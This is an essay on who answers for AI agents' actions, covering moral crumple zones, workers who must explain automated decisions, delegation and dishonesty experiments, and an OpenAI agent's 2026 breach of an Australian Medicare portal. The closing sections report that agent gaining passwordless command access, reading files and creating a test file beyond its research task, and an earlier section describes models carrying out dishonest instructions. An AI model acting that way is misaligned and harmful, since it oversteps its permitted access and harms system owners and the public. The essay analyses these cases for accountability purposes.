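Tracking can fail even when every action looks fine. A self-driving car may brake for each pedestrian and merge correctly while ignoring the driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that handles a professor's correspondence. Each time it turns down a meeting, it has a decent reason, such as a full diary. After a week, most of the people it has turned down are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor cares about supervising her students and would be appalled, but she could not have seen the pattern from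 any single refusal. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and checking the totals afterwards would be too late for the students already turned down.

Baum and colleagues want her to do most of her oversight before the agent starts. She would write down what the agent is for, what it may not do, which values it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She would then inspect what it did and revise the document. The document resembles Schiavi's envelope, but besides permissions it contains priorities such as "students matter more than journalists", which are not limits on what the agent may do. A new human assistant would pick up much of this by working in the department, but she cannot count on an agent to do so.

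Tracking and tracing show whether the named person had any real control over the agent. If a company registers an employee as an agent's owner without explaining how the agent works, tracing fails. If she understands the agent perfectly but it doesn't respond to the reasons that matter to her, tracking fails. The name itself mainly helps outsiders. An anonymous operator could meet both conditions, and the victim of the agent's next mistake would still not know whom to ask.

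Tracking also raises the question of whose control it is. Veluwenkamp points out that if some moral reasons apply to everyone, an agent that responds to them is not responding to any particular person's reasons, so tracking can't show who is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come with people's roles. The professor has a reason to make time for these students because she is their supervisor. The reply works for professors, doctors and officials, and Baum and colleagues accept that it limits their account to people with such roles. It is less clear what the reply implies for a hobbyist who releases an agent as a "social experiment".

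When something still goes wrong, Baum and colleagues hold the professor answerable because she had the chance to take precautions, though they don't think she is necessarily to blame. That seems right if she set up the agent herself. In a large organisation, though, often one person chooses the agent, another configures it and a third has to explain it.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks the wrong one of these people tends to take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator nearest to an automated system to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the operator can absorb the moral and legal consequences of a failure, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. Yeung borrowed Elish's phrase for the warning about human supervisors of court software.

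One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but someone who looks only at the last few minutes will miss that the automation had left them with little practice flying by hand at that height, then suddenly returned control to them at the most difficult moment.

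A criminal case in Arizona followed a similar pattern. In March 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But federal investigators also criticised the company for failing to assess the risks and supervise its drivers properly. A crumple zone can form even when the person in it is partly at fault, because others may then stop looking for anyone else who was responsible.

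Ordinary office work can put people in a milder version of this position. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who had used a workplace AI system for at least three months. Six were doctors, five worked in banking, and five were in management or had their work organised by such a system. Each worker was interviewed at their workplace for about an hour and a half and demonstrated the system they used.

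The doctors used AI as an assistant and still made the final decision. In the management group, the system's output was the default, both for assigning shifts at a restaurant chain and for helping a recruiting director. Nobody had to defend following it, but the recruiting director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

The bankers were worst off. Software approved or refused loans, and they had to explain the decisions to customers. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one said. When the system approved one customer and refused a friend in a very similar situation, another banker could only say, "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical or natural disaster. The managers thought the system had not taken these circumstances properly into account,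 but they had few ways to record the exception or change the result.

Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record", which is uncomfortably close to Schiavi's human-of-record. They call the problem an asymmetry between accountability and authority. The bankers wanted fairly modest things: reasons they could pass on, an idea of what the customer could change, and a way to correct the system when it had missed something.

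Sixteen people are too few to show how common this is. Every worker who had to explain a machine's decisions was in banking, so some of their frustration may come from how banks work rather than from the role. These systems also decided narrow questions, unlike an agent that can write, publish and spend. Still, SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a multi-year study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology with similar findings. Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić found that employers expected workers to justify AI decisions the workers had not made. Where workers could not keep learning from the people they explained decisions to, explaining tended to turn into pressure to accept the AI's answer.

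Advice to companies can make this worse. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail, and 72% of the 29 who replied agreed. The article about the panel recommended naming a human accountable for every decision and also governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles points out that a company can name a person much more easily than it can govern the whole system.

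None of this counts against naming a person who can refuse to launch the agent, change its limits and switch it off, as Schiavi's scheme requires. But authority and knowledge tend to belong to different people. An executive can stop a project but may not know how the agent behaves, while the engineer who reads its logs every day may have no power to stop anything. If a company has to name one person, that person will usually lack either the authority or the knowledge. It would be better to name both the executive and the engineer, and to say publicly what each of them decides.

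### How delegation affects honesty and blame

Part of the case for naming someone is that people behave worse when they act through a machine. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Nature, 2025), which reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, which they instructed by writing explicit rules for what to report, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a goal somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

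About 95% of people were honest when they reported for themselves, compared with about 75% when they delegated the report by writing explicit rules and 12% to 16% when they only had to set a goal. They seem to have found it much easier to ask for profit than to write "if the die shows one, report six", although both produce the same lie. Cheating rose in this way whether people had to delegate or chose to.

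In further studies, people gave written instructions either to another person or to a language model. They did not always ask the model to cheat more than they asked the person. But the models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than people did, and adding specific warnings usually reduced this without eliminating it. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may comply more or less often. The finding about goals is less likely to be out of date, since it concerns what people ask for.

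The sums were small, and the experiments did not test whether people cheat less when their name is on the agent. But they do support another part of Schiavi's scheme, which makes an owner write down exactly what the agent may do. If vague goals let people cheat without admitting it to themselves, this requirement could improve the owner's conduct as well as the agent's. It would not fully restore the owner's honesty, because even people who wrote explicit rules were less honest than people who acted for themselves.

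In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people whom they blamed for imaginary crashes in which a pedestrian died. Two drivers shared control of the car, and one driver could correct the other. If only one driver made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. But when a human and a machine both made errors, people blamed the machine less, as Elish would predict. Awad and colleagues worry that juries who judge this way would put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix their cars.

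People still hold some machines partly responsible. In *Intelligence Brings Responsibility* (2023), Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy compared how people judged two car warning systems, one that used AI and one that was purely mechanical. People described both as mere tools, yet they gave the AI system a share of the responsibility and the mechanical one none. They also gave the AI system more credit for accidents avoided than blame for accidents that happened.

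So people may put too much blame on a human who shares control with a machine, and some on software that most philosophers think cannot deserve any. The first mistake could easily harm a named owner. These findings come from judgements about short invented stories, though, and a court that hears weeks of evidence about who knew what may judge better.

### The Medicare breach

In a real case from Australia, these questions arose over an agent run by a large company. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards that the company normally puts on its public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then got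 into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data there.

According to OpenAI's later email, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of some of the server's program files, listed other files and created a small test file. The company found no sign that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

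Nobody appears to have told the agent to do this, but several parties had some control. OpenAI decided to run it without the usual safeguards in a setting where it could reach real government websites. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, ran a portal with a serious security flaw. The agent tracked the request it had been given but failed to track a reason any human researcher would have recognised, which is that you don't break into a government server to complete a report on health spending.

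OpenAI would have a fairly weak defence if it pleaded that it did not foresee this particular break-in. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* says that incidents of this kind "were warnings months ago". A company that removes safeguards from a capable agent also takes on a duty to watch it more closely. On these facts, the case looks more like ordinary carelessness than a responsibility gap, though someone with more evidence about OpenAI's precautions might disagree.

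It seems that nobody knew about the breach for almost two months. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The team told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

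The delay from 12 August to 10 September is harder to excuse than the breach itself, because by then people at OpenAI knew about the breach and no machine's autonomy prevented them from reporting it. The official review found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. The government caused some of the later delay, and the review also concluded that government procedures were not designed to identify this new kind of incident.

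It is less clear that OpenAI had a legal duty to report the breach quickly. The review recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting within a time limit. Ministers accepted all 18 recommendations, but this created no reporting rule and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). American law may not require such reports either. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026), speaking about other misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents, that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover such events. OpenAI said it was developing its own voluntary framework for disclosing them.

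OpenAI has answered in part. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, it apologised both for the breach and for how it had responded. It wrote that it intended "to take accountability" partly by helping Australia develop practical ways to identify and disclose such behaviour by AI. This is close to Kiener's idea that people can make themselves answerable after the fact. But taking responsibility is generous only when it goes beyond what someone already owes. If OpenAI was careless, it owed Australia an apology anyway, and it should not get to choose the terms on which it accounts for itself.

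Australia is still setting up the forum that could make OpenAI answer for the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, including on companies that don't promptly report cyber incidents. The review also suggested a new offence of failing to prevent harm, which would apply when a company's model does something harmful that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. The cyber security minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Several Australian experts had called for a prosecution over the June breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

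The Australian government has given the fullest account so far, even though its own agency was the victim. When a senator asked for the documents, the minister for government services had to table them, including messages that showed her colleagues' delays and their worry that OpenAI would announce the breach first. Parliament could demand this from a minister but had no comparable power over a company in San Francisco.

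A human-of-record for the agent would have helped less than one might expect, because OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and an employee named on millions of them could have read only a tiny fraction. Blaming that employee for what one agent did before dawn in Canberra would have been a clear case of a moral crumple zone. It would be better to name whoever approved running agents without the usual safeguards where they could reach other people's computers. That person made a decision they could understand and could have made differently, and a regulator could ask them to defend it.
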